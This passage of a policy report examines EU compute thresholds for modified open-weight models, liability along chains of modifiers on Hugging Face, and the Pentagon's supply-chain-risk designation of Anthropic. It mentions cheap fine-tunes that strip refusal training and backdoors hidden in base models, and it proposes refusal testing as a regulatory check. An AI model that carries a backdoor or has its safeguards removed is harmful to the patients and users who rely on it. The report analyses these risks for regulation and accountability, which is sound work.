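| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 300% | Yes, if it is on the EU market |

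The guidelines leave a gap in the case of the five modifiers. The final model has had 150 units of computation for every 100 that went into the original, so a third of its training came after the original provider published its summary. None of the five has to describe the data used in that third. The guidelines could close the gap by counting all the computation since the last documented version. The fifth modifier would then need to know what the other four had done, and the missing parent records on Hugging Face show that this information is often unavailable. This rule would also be hard on someone who made a tiny change just after the total passed the threshold.

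A model can pass a third in total without any single modifier doing so, and real chains can come close to this. Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained on about 35% more data than its ancestor Llama 2, but in two steps that added about 25% and 10%.

The fine-tune that removes refusals is a more serious problem. The threshold is about 33,000 times the computation it needs, so no adjustment to the sum would catch it. Such fine-tunes are also common. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety training or restrictions removed.

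The rule makes more sense for deciding who must document data, because computation roughly tracks the amount of new training and a $10 run leaves little to document. It fails as a measure of danger because a small change can undo a safeguard that the original provider relied on. Regulators could add a second trigger based on behaviour. For example, they could require a modifier to run the original model's refusal tests on the new one and publish any large drop in refusals. A test of 520 requests takes about 17 minutes at two seconds a reply. Enforcing the requirement against thousands of anonymous accounts would be harder.

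Other EU rules depend on use and risk. The AI Act treats the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so the hospital could take on much heavier duties if it let the chatbot decide which patients a doctor should see first, even though it had not trained any model. The Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone the rules for such uses until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it takes on a maker's liability for harm. The test is whether the change affects safety, so a $10 modification could qualify. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so a volunteer would probably be exempt.

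### Who should answer for a fault

Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The hospital, the volunteer, the university group, the company and Hugging Face all helped get the model to that patient.

The argument for holding the company responsible is that it can test the base model once for everybody. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $5,000 testing for the same weakness, they would spend $5 million repeating the same work. The company also has the training data, which nobody downstream can inspect. But it can't control what others do with published weights. If it had to answer for every later change, it might stop publishing weights, and the hospital would lose the chance to keep its patients' messages on its own machines.

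Modifiers know what they changed and can compare the model before and after, so the university group is the natural party to blame if the dose came from one of its 100,000 exchanges. It is harder to blame for a backdoor in the base model, which it had no practical way to find. Many modifiers are hobbyists who can't pay damages and don't use their real names on their accounts. In more than 80% of the chains that Stalnaker and colleagues studied, the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones, so a patient looking for the responsible modifier might have to trace several unrelated owners.

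The argument for holding the hospital responsible is that it chose to use the chatbot with patients. It is the only party that sees the finished system, with its prompts, guidelines and staff, and it can have a nurse check every draft. Patients can also identify it easily. But the hospital has the least information about the model. It can't test for a trigger it has never heard of, and if the law made it pay for every hidden fault, smaller hospitals might avoid useful tools or buy only from the few companies that could insure them.

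Nearly all these files pass through Hugging Face. It could require uploaders to name a parent model and a licence, keep records when a model disappears, and warn the owners of derived models about a fault. Its enforcement is uneven. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 it removed a model advertised for cyberattacks while similar ones stayed online. The hub holds more than 3 million models and can't judge them all. If it were liable for every bad one, it would have reason to delete legitimate research, and people could move the dangerous files to another site.

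The best arrangement probably combines these. The hospital should be liable to the patient first, because the patient has no way to investigate the chain. It should then be able to recover the cost from whoever introduced the fault and could reasonably have found it. If the dose came from an impostor doctor's answers, the hospital would recover the cost from the university group. If a staff member removed the nurse's check, the hospital would pay the cost itself. Hugging Face's duties could be narrower, such as keeping records and acting on specific warnings.

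This works only if the hospital can show where the fault began, so every party should have to record its own inputs and changes. A short form would be enough for hobbyists. The hospital or its insurer will still have to bear some losses, because the volunteer may be untraceable. The hospital can reduce that risk by choosing a supplier that identifies itself and accepts liability in a contract, though it may have to pay for a model it could otherwise download for free.

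### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US procurement law defines "supply-chain risk" as the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system through its suppliers. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic after a dispute over military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions.

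A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

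The risk in this case was the supplier's control over the model, rather than a bad file or a hidden backdoor. Every provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them, not only Anthropic. A customer that holds its own copy of the weights and checks the hash is protected from later changes, but it still depends on how the supplier trained the model.
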